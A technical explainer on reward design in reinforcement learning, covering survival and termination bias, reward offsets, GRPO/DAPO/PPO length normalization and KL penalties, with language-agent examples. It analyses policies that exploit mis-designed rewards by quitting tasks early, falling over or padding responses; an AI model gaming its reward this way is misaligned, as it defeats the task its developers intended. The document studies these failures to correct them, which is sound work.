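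They also tried leaving the discriminator untrained, so it always gave D = 0.5 and every step received the same positive reward. This reward contains no information about the expert. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, the policy still reached about a third of the expert's score and beat a policy trained to copy the expert's actions directly. Staying upright is much of the task, and a constant positive reward is enough to teach it.

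The same positive formula failed when the task was to finish in as few steps as possible. A simulated robot arm had to reach a block or push one block next to another. With 600 human demonstrations, the policy completely failed to copy the expert.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call these effects survival bias and termination bias. They calculate that even a perfect discriminator, which gives a fixed reward for each expert action and none for any other, makes looping at least as good as finishing when γ is 0.618 or higher. Most training uses a γ much closer to 1.

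The experiments used five small grid worlds. In Empty and DoorKey, an episode can end early only at the goal. In the other three, it can also end early in failure. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red door counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent must open the red door before the blue one, and opening the blue door always ends the episode. In DistShift, touching lava ends the episode. The table shows success rates over three training runs with 20 test episodes each. "Constant" means a fixed negative reward from an untrained discriminator, "DAC" is the method of Kostrikov and colleagues, and "neutral" is the formula log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative.

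| Task | Positive | Negative | Constant | DAC | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DoorKey | 0% | 100% | 25% | 83% | 100% |
| GoToDoor | 0% | 93% | 38% | 26% | 97% |
| RedBlueDoors | 0% | 83% | 0% | 70% | 91% |
| DistShift | 0% | 85% | 65% | 76% | 97% |

With the positive formula, every episode in all five tasks ran to the time limit. The constant reward solved Empty perfectly without any demonstrations, because the only way to stop the penalty was to reach the goal. In GoToDoor, it sent the agent to the nearest door, which is red about a quarter of the time. (The paper gives the success rate as 25% in its text and 38% in its table.) Episodes in GoToDoor were shorter with the negative formula than with the neutral one, but the success rate was also lower, so some of the time saved came from opening the wrong door.

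Rewards that can take either sign don't always work, however. Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, compared eight reward formulas on six simulated control tasks, using a scale where scores near 1 mean good imitation and scores near 0 mean failure. The neutral formula, which can give rewards of either sign, scored about 0 on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, while the positive formula scored above 0.9 on all six tasks. On HalfCheetah and Reacher, every formula scored between 0.88 and 1.11. The standard versions of these two tasks run for a fixed number of steps, so the sign of the reward can't affect episode length.

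Kostrikov and colleagues offer a likely explanation for the neutral formula's failures. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognizes the clumsy policy, so most rewards are negative even though the formula allows both signs. Because the reward after termination is zero, a policy whose average reward is negative does better by ending the episode early. For a walking robot, the quickest way to do that is to fall over.

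A large positive constant can also do harm. Using D as the reward, which lies between 0 and 1, worked on all six of Wang's tasks, but using e^D, which lies between 1 and 2.7, failed on Ant and scored only 0.24 on Walker2d. Wang guesses that a guaranteed reward of at least 1 per step is too much for behavior that looks nothing like the expert's.

### Subtracting 10 from every reward

Imitation learning changes the shape of the reward as well as its sign. Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward*, ran a more direct test on the task of balancing a two-jointed pole on a moving cart. The original reward is positive, with a maximum of 10 per step, and the episode ends when the pole falls. Kobayashi subtracted 10 from every reward, which made them all negative without changing their shape, and trained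 12 policies per setting with algorithms based on PPO and SAC.

The table gives average scores in the original rewards for three ways of setting the value after an episode ends.

| Value after the end | PPO-based, original | PPO-based, minus 10 | SAC-based, original | SAC-based, minus 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5,501 | 36 | 8,662 | 36 |
| As if the episode continued | 1,031 | 61 | 9,357 | 6,443 |
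| Deliberately low | 8,003 | 6,020 | 9,358 | 8,132 |

With the usual value of zero, the offset destroyed performance under both algorithms. A score of 36 means the pole fell after about four steps. The same thing happened in a second physics simulator.

Kobayashi writes that the offsets should not change the optimal policy, citing the 1999 theorem on potential-based shaping, but that theorem doesn't cover a constant offset in a task with final states. Balancing for the full 1,000 steps earns about 9,357 in the original rewards. After the shift, it earns about −643, while falling after four steps earns about −4. The policies that fell had found a much better solution to the shifted problem, so their falling wasn't a training failure.

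A real robot showed the same pattern. It hung from a bar and had to swing by moving its five joints together, and the episode ended if any motor drew more than 1 ampere. The reward for swinging was always negative. When the value after termination was set to zero, the robot learned to trip the current limit as fast as possible.

A shift can also cause failure by disrupting the training process. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) trained PPO agents to defend a simulated computer network and added various constants to the rewards. The PPO code limited the combined size of the value and policy gradients. A shift produced very large value errors, so the limit also shrank the policy updates, and learning almost stopped. A different implementation could avoid this problem without changing the rewards.

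### Giving the end a value

The most direct remedy is to let the end of an episode move with the other rewards. Imagine that after termination the agent stays in a final state that pays r_end at every step, forever. Its value is r_end/(1 − γ) instead of zero. If the designer adds c to r_end as well as to every other reward, the offset contributes

$$c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^T\,\frac{c}{1-\gamma} = \frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

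The length T has dropped out, so the offset no longer affects how policies rank. Without discounting, the equivalent for a time limit of N steps is a final reward of c(N − T), which covers the unused steps. In the quitting example with a limit of 100 steps, the offset and final reward together subtract 2.0 from the return whether the agent quits or attempts the task, so it should attempt the task at any positive p.

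In imitation learning, the right reward for ending an episode is unknown, so Discriminator-Actor-Critic learns it. The method adds the final state to the recorded episodes of both the expert and the policy, with an extra input that marks it, and the discriminator scores it like any other state. If the expert's episodes usually end and the policy's don't, the discriminator treats ending as expert behavior and gives it a higher reward. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned to copy the human demonstrations. Kostrikov and colleagues also tried adding the whole amount r_end/(1 − γ) at once, but this was much less stable.

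This method's weakness is that all endings share one final state. In GoToDoor it succeeded only 26% of the time, about as often as choosing a door at random. Jena and colleagues argue that when much of the expected reward comes from the final state, the policy has little incentive to reach it in any particular way. A designer who writes the rewards by hand can avoid this by giving each kind of ending its own value.

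Kobayashi's remedy sets the value after an episode ends to the value network's prediction for the final state, as if the episode had continued, minus a correction that is never negative. The prediction already contains the offset, so the value after the end shifts with the rewards. The correction makes ending slightly worse than continuing, and it shrinks when the state has stopped changing. The remedy fixed learning on the pole-balancing task, and on the real robot it was the only version that learned to swing. But it also penalizes endings that are successes, so it can keep a policy exploring after it has found a good solution. Results on two tasks with rare rewards were mixed.

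A simpler option is to choose deliberately whether rewards are positive or negative. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) learned reward functions from preferences between simulated aircraft maneuvers. The preferences didn't determine the sign of the rewards, so the researchers chose it themselves. They used negative rewards for a landing task, where an episode usually ends in success, and positive ones for two tasks of fixed length, where the choice made no difference to the objective. This approach works as long as bad endings are rare and the designer knows which endings are good.

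### Time limits

Truncation needs different treatment from termination. In the earlier cart-and-pole task, suppose the reward is 1 per step and γ = 0.99. A well-balanced pole then has a value of 100, the sum of its discounted future rewards. If the program treats the cutoff at 500 steps as a termination, the value network's training target for the same balanced pole is only 1 at the last step. The network usually doesn't receive the step count as input, so it learns an average of these conflicting targets. With a reward of −1 per step, the error reverses. The true value is −100 but the program records −1, which makes reaching the time limit appear better than it is.

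Kobayashi tested this on Reacher, a simulated-arm task that always runs for the same number of steps, so an offset can't change which policy is best. When Kobayashi added 10 to every reward and treated the cutoff as a termination, the PPO-based algorithm scored −12.0 and the SAC-based one −15.2. Using the predicted value at the cutoff instead raised these scores to −7.2 and −6.1.

The same rule is wrong for real terminations. In the pole-balancing task, valuing a fall as if the episode had continued cut the PPO-based score from 5,501 to 1,031, even with the original rewards. The robot on the bar also kept tripping its current limit under this rule, because its reward didn't reflect the cause. A training program therefore has to record why each episode stopped. If a time limit is part of the task, such as a deadline that the deployed agent will also face, reaching it is a termination, and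 the policy's input should include the time left.

Handling truncation correctly doesn't remove survival bias. In the wandering example with c = +0.02 and γ = 0.99, wandering forever is worth 2.0 and finishing in 5 steps is worth about 1.06. A value network that handles the cutoff correctly will learn these values, which favor wandering.

### Reward centering in a task that ends

Reward centering subtracts the average reward from the reward at each step. In a task that ends, this changes the objective unless the program also shifts the value of the final state.

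In the cart-pole task, every step gives a reward of 1, so the average reward is 1 and every centered reward is 0. A policy that drops the pole immediately then has the same return as one that balances it for 500 steps, which leaves nothing to learn. The same happens in a maze with a reward of −1 per step, where centering means that reaching the exit no longer improves the return.

When rewards are rare, centering can make an agent quit. Suppose an agent works on many tasks and succeeds half the time in 25 steps, for an average reward of 0.02 per step. Centering then subtracts 0.02 at every step, the same penalty as in the quitting example. On a harder task that takes 20 steps, the agent should give up whenever its chance of success is below 38%.

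Abandoning a slow task can be right if a new task starts as soon as the old one ends and the goal is to collect as much reward as possible per step. The robot tasks with resets that Wan and colleagues used work this way, so centering is safe there. Maximizing reward per step is a different goal from maximizing reward per episode, however, and a designer should choose between them deliberately.

In an episodic task, an engineer who only wants smaller or less noisy numbers can instead use a baseline or subtract a constant once per episode.

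### Language agents

Most published training recipes for language agents avoid the problem because they give no reward for individual steps, so an agent gains nothing by quitting early or stalling. *EPO* (2025) trains agents on simulated household tasks and science experiments with a reward of 1 or 0 at the last turn and no discounting. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also uses a single reward when the interaction ends.

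Engineers have reason to add a small penalty per step, since each turn of a large model takes time and money. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) proves that standardizing returns removes a constant reward offset, such as this penalty, but the proof assumes that every episode has the same number of steps. When lengths differ, longer episodes accumulate a larger total penalty, and standardization keeps those differences.

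GRPO can even magnify a small incentive to quit early. Suppose it samples four episodes of a hard task. Three fail after 20 steps, and the agent quits the fourth after one step. If all four get a reward of 0, the policy-gradient update is zero. With a penalty of 0.02 per step, the returns are −0.40 three times and −0.02 once. Their mean is −0.305 and their standard deviation is 0.165, so the advantages are −0.58 for each failed attempt and +1.73 for quitting. These are the same advantages as in the first example of GRPO, where the group had one correct answer and three wrong ones. A penalty a thousand times smaller would give the same advantages, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor (ignoring the small constant that most code adds to it). On tasks the model almost never solves, even a tiny step penalty therefore reinforces quitting as strongly as GRPO would reinforce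 a single correct answer. The problem is milder in Dr. GRPO, because its advantages shrink with the penalty.

This is a prediction from the formulas, and there seem to be no direct tests of a flat per-step penalty on language agents. The nearest evidence is for a more targeted penalty. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on text-based games, with and without a penalty meant to make exploration more productive. The penalized agent repeated fewer observations and tried fewer impossible actions. It averaged 30.3 actions per episode instead of 33.8 on one set of test games, and 32.1 instead of 34.4 on another. During training, its episodes became shorter because it succeeded more often, not because it quit. With one run per setting, this shows only that shorter episodes can be a good sign.

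Quitting early may be especially harmful for these agents. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compared models before and after this kind of training. The trained model's advantage came later in an episode, mainly from recovering after errors, and it shrank or even reversed when the agent had few turns. The trained model did not choose consistently better actions at each step, and early in an episode it sometimes did worse than the original. A per-step penalty discourages the agent from reaching the later turns, where most of the benefit of training appears.

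## Response length and verbosity

A language model's response is also an episode whose length the policy controls. Most recipes give it a single undiscounted reward that doesn't depend on length, but responses often get much longer during training. The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, one trained only to continue text. Its responses kept getting longer during training, and many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to reflect and check its work. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that some of the growth could come from the way GRPO averages over tokens.

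### Dividing by response length

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage and then divides the response's total by its length. A token in a 2,500-token response therefore counts a fifth as much as one in a 500-token response. As a result, GRPO reinforces short correct answers more strongly than long ones and penalizes long wrong answers less than short ones.

Suppose a model is equally likely to end an answer at 100 tokens or continue it to 1,000, and the answer is wrong either way. Both versions get an advantage of −0.58. If the advantage isn't divided by response length, the updates against ending and continuing cancel on average. With the division, ending gets a weight of −0.0058 and continuing gets −0.00058, so the model becomes less likely to end the answer at 100 tokens.

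The division also stops the baseline from dropping out of the expected gradient. Leaving aside clipping and the standard deviation, the update follows the gradient of the average of

$$\frac{R-b}{|y|} = \frac{R}{|y|} - \frac{b}{|y|}$$

with the baseline b held fixed. A baseline is harmless when it counts equally for every response. Here it counts in proportion to 1/|y|, so subtracting it works like a charge that the model can reduce by writing more. With no baseline, a wrong answer is worth 0 at any length. With a baseline of 0.25, it is worth −0.0005 at 500 tokens and −0.0001 at 2,500. The incentive for long wrong answers therefore comes from the baseline and the division together, and it is stronger on prompts that the model often solves.

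Right answers have the opposite incentive, which is to be shorter. With the same baseline, a right answer gets 0.0015 per token at 500 tokens and 0.0003 at 2,500. The centered rewards in a group sum to zero, so at equal lengths the two incentives have the same total weight. By this argument, right answers should get shorter and wrong ones longer, but the average response need not grow.

DAPO, the GRPO variant that discards silent groups, averages differently. It adds up the clipped terms C_i(t) for all tokens in the group and divides once, by the group's total number of tokens:

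$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} C_i(t)}{|y_1|+|y_2|+\dots+|y_G|}$$

The table shows the weight on each token, in ten-thousandths, for a group with one right answer of 500 tokens, two wrong answers of 500 tokens each and one wrong answer of 2,500 tokens. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant, here 1,000. Only the ratios within a column matter.

| Response | GRPO | DAPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
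| Right, 500 tokens | 8.7 | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| Wrong, 500 tokens | −2.9 | −1.4 | −0.6 |
| Wrong, 2,500 tokens | −0.6 | −1.4 | −0.6 |

DAPO and Dr. GRPO both give equal weight to tokens in long and short wrong answers to the same prompt, but they differ in how they weight tokens across prompts. If responses average 8,000 tokens for one prompt and 1,000 for another, DAPO's formula gives each token in the first prompt's responses an eighth of the weight of a token in the second's, while Dr. GRPO weights them equally. Hard prompts tend to draw long responses, so DAPO's average favors easier prompts. Dividing by the token count of the whole batch avoids this, because all prompts in the batch then share one divisor.

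PPO's formula does not divide by response length, but PPO implementations often do. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* lists five popular open-source implementations that divide this way, some of which did so before GRPO existed. The researchers guess that the practice comes from pretraining, where text is packed into blocks of one fixed length, so dividing by length only divides by a constant and is harmless.

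### Runs with and without the division

In their main comparison, the same researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and no KL penalty. Under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO, responses lengthened as the reward rose. When the reward began to level off, GRPO's responses kept growing, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's. A Llama model with extra training on mathematical text gave a similar result. Under GRPO, its accuracy and response length rose together, which an observer could easily mistake for the emergence of long reasoning.

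These runs don't isolate the effect of dividing by length, because Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the standard deviation. Removing this second division changes the weights of hard and easy prompts, which could also affect length.

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, made a cleaner comparison between GRPO's averaging and DAPO's, keeping the standard deviation and removing the KL penalty in both conditions. They trained two small models on the same mathematics problems, with 16 responses per prompt. One was Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a base model, and the other was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned to reason at length by imitating a stronger model.

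On the base model, GRPO's average gave lower accuracy than the other average, and the model's wrong answers were much longer than its right ones. On the distilled model, the two averages did about equally well. Nohara and colleagues attribute the difference to how much response lengths varied at the start. For responses to the same prompt, the standard deviation of length was 1.10 times the mean in the base model and 0.45 times the mean in the distilled one. When responses have similar lengths, dividing by length is close to dividing by a constant, so it has little effect.

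In the same study, the researchers also tried a published method that trains on only the shortest responses, here 8 out of every 16, and so gives the long ones no weight. The method is meant to shorten responses, but in their runs it made them longer than DAPO's with both models. They suspect that long wrong answers went unpunished because the filter removed them from training. This would be an extreme form of GRPO's length bias, which weakens the penalty on long wrong answers.

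Length also depends on settings unrelated to averaging. Nohara and colleagues saw responses get shorter and accuracy fall with DAPO's default batch sizes, which allow 16 updates per batch of responses, whereas responses grew steadily and accuracy held up with one update per batch. A trend in length is therefore poor evidence for any single cause unless everything else stays fixed.

Longer responses are sometimes more accurate. On the base model, accuracy generally rose with length. On the distilled model, it peaked at an intermediate length, and runs without a length penalty ended up past that peak. At those longer lengths, the model's most common answer to a question was right at least as often as before, but its answers varied more, so a single response was less reliable.

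### Training on only right or only wrong answers

If dividing by length makes responses grow, then training on wrong answers alone should lengthen responses, and training on right answers alone should shorten them. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, though their aim was to see what models learn from each kind of answer. They computed GRPO's advantages from the full group as usual and then removed all the right or all the wrong responses before the update.

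They report accuracy instead of length, but they measured it with responses limited to 32,768 tokens and again with a limit of 8,192. A model that writes long responses should lose more accuracy under the tighter limit. The table gives that loss in percentage points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on two competition benchmarks. The last two columns give the results when they repeated the training with Dr. GRPO, the unbiased variant.

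| Trained on | AIME 2024, GRPO | AMC 2023, GRPO | AIME 2024, unbiased | AMC 2023, unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers only | 5.26 | 4.76 | 4.90 | 4.24 |
| Right answers only | 3.75 | 2.41 | 3.70 | 2.56 |

The model trained on wrong answers loses more under GRPO, as the argument predicts. But removing the bias only shrinks the gap from 1.51 to 1.20 points on AIME and from 2.35 to 1.68 on AMC, so something else about training on wrong answers seems to matter more. In line with Mu and colleagues' account, lowering the probability of wrong answers may spread that probability over many other responses, some of them long.

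The original model lost 9.58 and 10.39 points, so even training on wrong answers alone made the model less dependent on long responses. Given the length bias, one would expect the opposite. The training limit of 8,192 tokens probably explains the result. A response that reaches the limit without an answer counts as wrong, so this training also discourages responses that never finish. However, accuracy under a limit measures length only indirectly, and the differences are small.

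Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, put more of the blame on how GRPO shares credit. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, whether or not it helped, and they argue that this combines with the length division to encourage padding. Equal credit can't encourage padding by itself, because with a single undiscounted reward at the end, the same return follows every token. The bias they describe must therefore come from the length division.

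### The sign of the reward under PPO

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* that PPO favors longer responses when the reward is negative and shorter ones when it is positive.

Their theorem covers a response of T tokens with a single reward r at the end and no discounting. Let V_last be the value network's prediction just before the last token. The final surprise is then r − V_last. Generalized advantage estimation passes it back to earlier tokens with shrinking weights, which for a long response add up to 1/(1 − λ), or 20 at the common setting of λ = 0.95. Averaging over the T tokens gives a loss of about

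$$L \approx -\frac{r - V_{\text{last}}}{T\,(1-\lambda)}$$

for λ below 1. The error is at most about ε/(1 − λ), where ε is the largest change in the value prediction from one token to the next. The theorem also assumes that r − V_last has the same sign as r.

With r = −0.5 and V_last = 0, the loss is 0.01 for a 1,000-token response and 0.001 for a 10,000-token one, so longer failures have a smaller loss. When the reward is positive, the loss is negative and is lowest for short responses. At λ = 1, the main term is −(r − V_last), which doesn't depend on length.

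To test this, Fatemi and colleagues used PPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on four olympiad problems that it had never solved in many attempts. They set λ to 0.95 and limited responses to 20,000 tokens. The reward was 1 for a correct boxed answer, −0.5 for a wrong boxed answer and −1 for no boxed answer. Every response in this run got −0.5. During training, the loss fell as responses became longer. The researchers take this as direct evidence that minimizing the loss drives the growth in length.

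GRPO has no comparable signal on such problems, because every group is silent and only the KL penalty can then change the length.

### Does a smaller loss make responses longer?

The argument infers a preference for longer responses from a smaller loss, and that inference doesn't hold in general. The program samples the responses before it computes the loss, so their lengths are already fixed and the update can change only the probabilities of their tokens. The size of the loss is weak evidence of the direction of that change. For example, with a fixed divisor, adding 1 to every advantage lowers the loss but doesn't change the expected gradient.

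The correlation in the experiment is also weak evidence. The formula has T in the denominator, so the loss falls whenever responses get longer, whatever the cause. It also falls as the value network learns to predict −0.5, even if the length never changes. A run with a constant reward of +0.5 would be a better test, since the theory then predicts shorter responses.

Training nevertheless pushes the policy toward longer responses in this setting. Suppose the value network predicts 0 everywhere, the reward is always −0.5, and the model has a 1% chance of ending at each token. If the model ends now, the end token gets an advantage of −0.5. If it continues, λ shrinks the penalty by 5% for each token of delay, so the average advantage of continuing is only −0.08. The update therefore makes the end token less likely. This happens because λ acts like a discount factor when the value network predicts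 0. At λ = 1, both choices get an advantage of −0.5, and the update favors neither.

Fatemi and colleagues seem to be right about the direction of the effect, though a smaller loss doesn't seem to be the cause. The effect depends on the value network's predictions being wrong. Once the network predicts −0.5 at every token, every surprise is zero, and so is every advantage. The surprises in a response add up to the reward minus the prediction at the start, so it matters whether the reward is above or below that prediction, not whether it is positive.

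They answer this in their appendix, arguing that a penalty for departing from its previous predictions keeps the value network from ever reaching the true return. But the previous predictions also change with each update, so the penalty slows the network without stopping it. If the true return is −0.5 and each update covers a tenth of the remaining distance, a prediction that starts at 0 moves to −0.05, then to −0.095, and is within 0.003 of −0.5 after 50 updates. The delay could still be substantial in long responses, because at λ = 0.95 the final reward directly affects mainly the last few dozen tokens. Predictions for earlier tokens have to be trained on the network's own predictions.

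Under PPO, even an offset added to the reward only once per response can affect length until the value network adjusts. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes finishing look worse than expected, which favors longer responses, and adding 1 favors shorter ones.

A second run on four unsolvable problems, at λ = 1, might have served as a control, but the value network's training targets grew exponentially from about step 100, even though the reward stayed at −0.5. Fatemi and colleagues attribute this growth to λ = 1. That is doubtful, because at λ = 1 the target is the advantage plus the old prediction, and the predictions cancel to leave exactly −0.5. The growth must have had another source, such as rounding errors or an additional term in the reward.

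### The objection to the length-bias argument

Fatemi and colleagues also reject the explanation in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They argue that dividing by length doesn't simply shrink the loss, because a longer response also adds terms to the sum. They are right about the loss. At the first update after sampling, every probability ratio is 1, so the average over a response's tokens equals its advantage, whatever its length.

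However, the length-bias argument is about the gradient, where each token's contribution is still divided by the response length. These contributions mostly point in different directions in weight space, so their sum usually grows more slowly than the number of tokens. If the directions were unrelated, a response four times as long would have a total gradient only half as large after the division. The correct gradient for a whole response is the undivided sum, so dividing by a varying length changes the objective.

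They replace the length-bias argument with two theorems about GRPO. One is that lowering the probability of the end token reduces the loss when the advantage is negative. This is true, but it is also true of every other token in the response. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens has one end token and 999 tokens where the model continued, and the update makes continuing less likely at those positions too. As in the earlier example, these effects cancel on average unless something weights them differently.

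The other theorem shows that when two right answers have the same advantage, the first token of the shorter one generally gets the larger gradient, because of the ratio of the two lengths. This is the length bias for right answers in another form. The 1/T in Fatemi and colleagues' PPO theorem also comes from averaging the loss over the response. Without that average, the main term of the loss is −(r − V_last)/(1 − λ), which has no length term. The two papers therefore disagree less than their authors suggest. The separate contribution of Fatemi and colleagues is the effect of λ while the value network is still catching up.

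Their experiments on solvable problems are consistent with this account, but also with others. They trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with PPO on eight problems that it could sometimes solve. Average response length over four benchmarks fell from 6,848 to 3,119 tokens, and average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4%. The rise came entirely from a multiple-choice science benchmark, while accuracy on the three mathematics benchmarks fell by 1 to 3 points. They also chose checkpoints partly for their short responses.

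Training would be expected to shorten responses here even without any bias. Before training, the model's correct answers on MATH-500 averaged 3,518 tokens and its incorrect ones 11,519. Part of that gap exists because hard questions lead to longer answers and more mistakes. But if correct answers also tend to be shorter than incorrect ones on the same question, any method that makes correct answers more likely will reduce the average length. Responses also became shorter in a run at λ = 1, though more slowly, so a low λ can't be the whole explanation.

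### Whitened rewards in PPO

Standardizing the rewards themselves can also put pressure on response length. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt a 2020 OpenAI project that trained models to summarize Reddit posts. They used Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, a reward model trained on human preferences, and a limit of 53 tokens per summary. GPT-3.5 then compared the models' summaries with ones written by people.

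In a comparison of training with and without reward whitening, whitening made the summaries shorter, and GPT-3.5 preferred them less often. The lower preference seems to be mostly due to length, because the judge generally favored longer summaries. When summaries were of similar length relative to the human-written ones, the two versions did about equally well. Someone who looked only at the overall preference rate would have concluded that whitening harmed quality.

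The paper doesn't explain why whitening shortened the summaries, but the code it prints suggests a possible reason. The function standardizes the rewards in a minibatch, using their mean μ and standard deviation σ. It then adds the mean back, apparently to avoid shifting the rewards. But it adds back μ after the division, when the mean it removed has become μ/σ. A reward r turns into

$$r' = \frac{r-\mu}{\sigma} + \mu = \frac{r}{\sigma} + \mu\left(1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}\right)$$

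The second term is a constant. PPO gives every token its own reward, so this constant acts as a per-token offset.

For example, if summaries are 50 tokens long, with a KL penalty of 0.02 per token and a score of 4.5 at the end, the mean reward per token is 0.07 and the standard deviation is 0.63. The offset is then 0.07 × (1 − 1/0.63), or −0.041 per token. Over ten extra tokens, it lowers the total whitened reward by 0.41, equivalent to 0.26 points of the original score, which gives the policy a modest but steady incentive to write less.

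The offset's sign can change during training. With a score of −3.5, the mean is negative and the offset is +0.09, which favors longer summaries. Once scores exceed roughly 7, the standard deviation passes 1 and the offset becomes positive again. In between, the offset is negative and favors shorter summaries. The scores that Huang and colleagues report for trained models fall in this middle range.

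The offset may have caused the shorter summaries, but nobody seems to have tested this. The explanation also depends on how the program treats the padding it adds after the end token. If the padded positions also receive the offset and count toward the return, every summary gets the same total offset and the incentive to be short disappears. A direct test would be to divide the rewards by σ without shifting them, which leaves no offset. Dividing the whole reward by one number also keeps the balance between the score and the KL penalty, so any remaining effect on length would need a different explanation.

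### Rewards for segments of text

A related problem arises when a reward model scores parts of a response. In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model that scores each short segment, such as a phrase, separately. To learn from preferences between whole responses, they compare the average segment reward of each response, but PPO then maximizes the sum of the segment rewards.

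Adding the same constant to every segment reward raises the average for both responses in a comparison equally, so the preference data don't determine the constant. This is harmless for ordinary reward models, because each response receives the constant once. Here, a response with 40 segments receives it 40 times and a response with 20 segments receives it 20 times. The constant therefore determines whether the policy gains or loses reward by writing another average segment.

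Yin and colleagues found that the mean and standard deviation of whole-response rewards were unsuitable for normalizing the rewards of individual segments, so they fit a mean and standard deviation for each relative position in the response and use these to standardize every segment's reward. An average segment then gets a reward of about 0 wherever it appears, so padding a response with average segments should bring little benefit. They present this method as a way to get the scale right and stabilize training, but it also removes much of an arbitrary incentive to write longer responses.

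### A penalty for a missing end token

The summarization project also had to handle summaries that reach the length limit without an end token. The reward model learns to score only complete texts, so its score for an unfinished one is not meaningful. Huang and colleagues give these summaries a fixed reward of −1, and they suspect the original project did the same. They describe this as a penalty that keeps summaries short.

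A reward of −1 is a penalty only if finishing would have scored more than −1. Huang and colleagues shift the reward model's scores so that the human-written summaries in the training data average 0, but many of those summaries may still score below −1. On a separate set of summaries, the 6.9-billion-parameter reward model's scores had a standard deviation of about 1.9. If scores for the human summaries vary as much and roughly follow a bell curve, about 30% of them are below −1.

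The model's own summaries can score even lower at the start of training. For two example posts, the paper gives the scores of the human summaries and of a 1-billion-parameter model's summaries before and after PPO.

| Summary | First post | Second post |
|---|---|---|
| Model before PPO | −3.4 | −4.0 |
| Human-written | −1.7 | 1.3 |
| Model after PPO | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| No end token (fixed) | −1 | −1 |

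Before PPO, running to the length limit would have earned more reward than the model's finished summary on both posts, and more than the human summary on the first. The intended penalty therefore acted as a bonus of 2.4 and 3.0 points on these posts. After PPO, it acted as a penalty on both.

The trained models nonetheless learned to finish every summary, probably because they were first trained to imitate human summaries that all ended with the token, so unfinished ones were rare from the beginning. Scores then rose past −1 before the bonus could do much harm. Two examples also can't show how common the problem was. The risk would be greater with a base model that often fails to stop, or with a reward model that gives low scores to honest attempts at a hard prompt.

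When unfinished responses get a fixed reward of −1, a finished response that scores below −1 is treated as worse than an unfinished one. Whitening the rewards doesn't solve this, because it keeps them in the same order. The fixed reward has to be lower than the scores that finished responses actually get, for example a set distance below the lowest score in the batch. The problem doesn't arise when the engineer sets every reward by hand. In the scheme that Fatemi and colleagues used, a response that runs out of tokens before giving an answer gets −1 and a finished wrong answer gets −0.5, so a finished response always gets a higher reward.

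## The KL penalty and the size of rewards

With a KL penalty, training trades reward against distance from the reference policy, so doubling the rewards changes the learned policy. Without the penalty, an engineer can undo a constant reward scale by changing the learning rate. Adding the same constant to each response's reward makes no difference in either case, unless a nonlinear function transforms the rewards before training uses them.

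### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, training with a KL penalty maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

The best policy is the reference policy multiplied by an exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

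The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this form to work in control theory by Todorov and Kappen in the 2000s. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. Taking logarithms shows that R(y) equals β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into J cancels the reference policy and leaves

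$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are the same, so π\* is the unique maximum.

Adding a constant c to every response's reward multiplies each e^(R/β) term by e^(c/β). The normalizer Z changes by the same factor, so the offset cancels, even if c differs from prompt to prompt. Doubling the rewards turns e^(R/β) into e^(2R/β), as halving β would.

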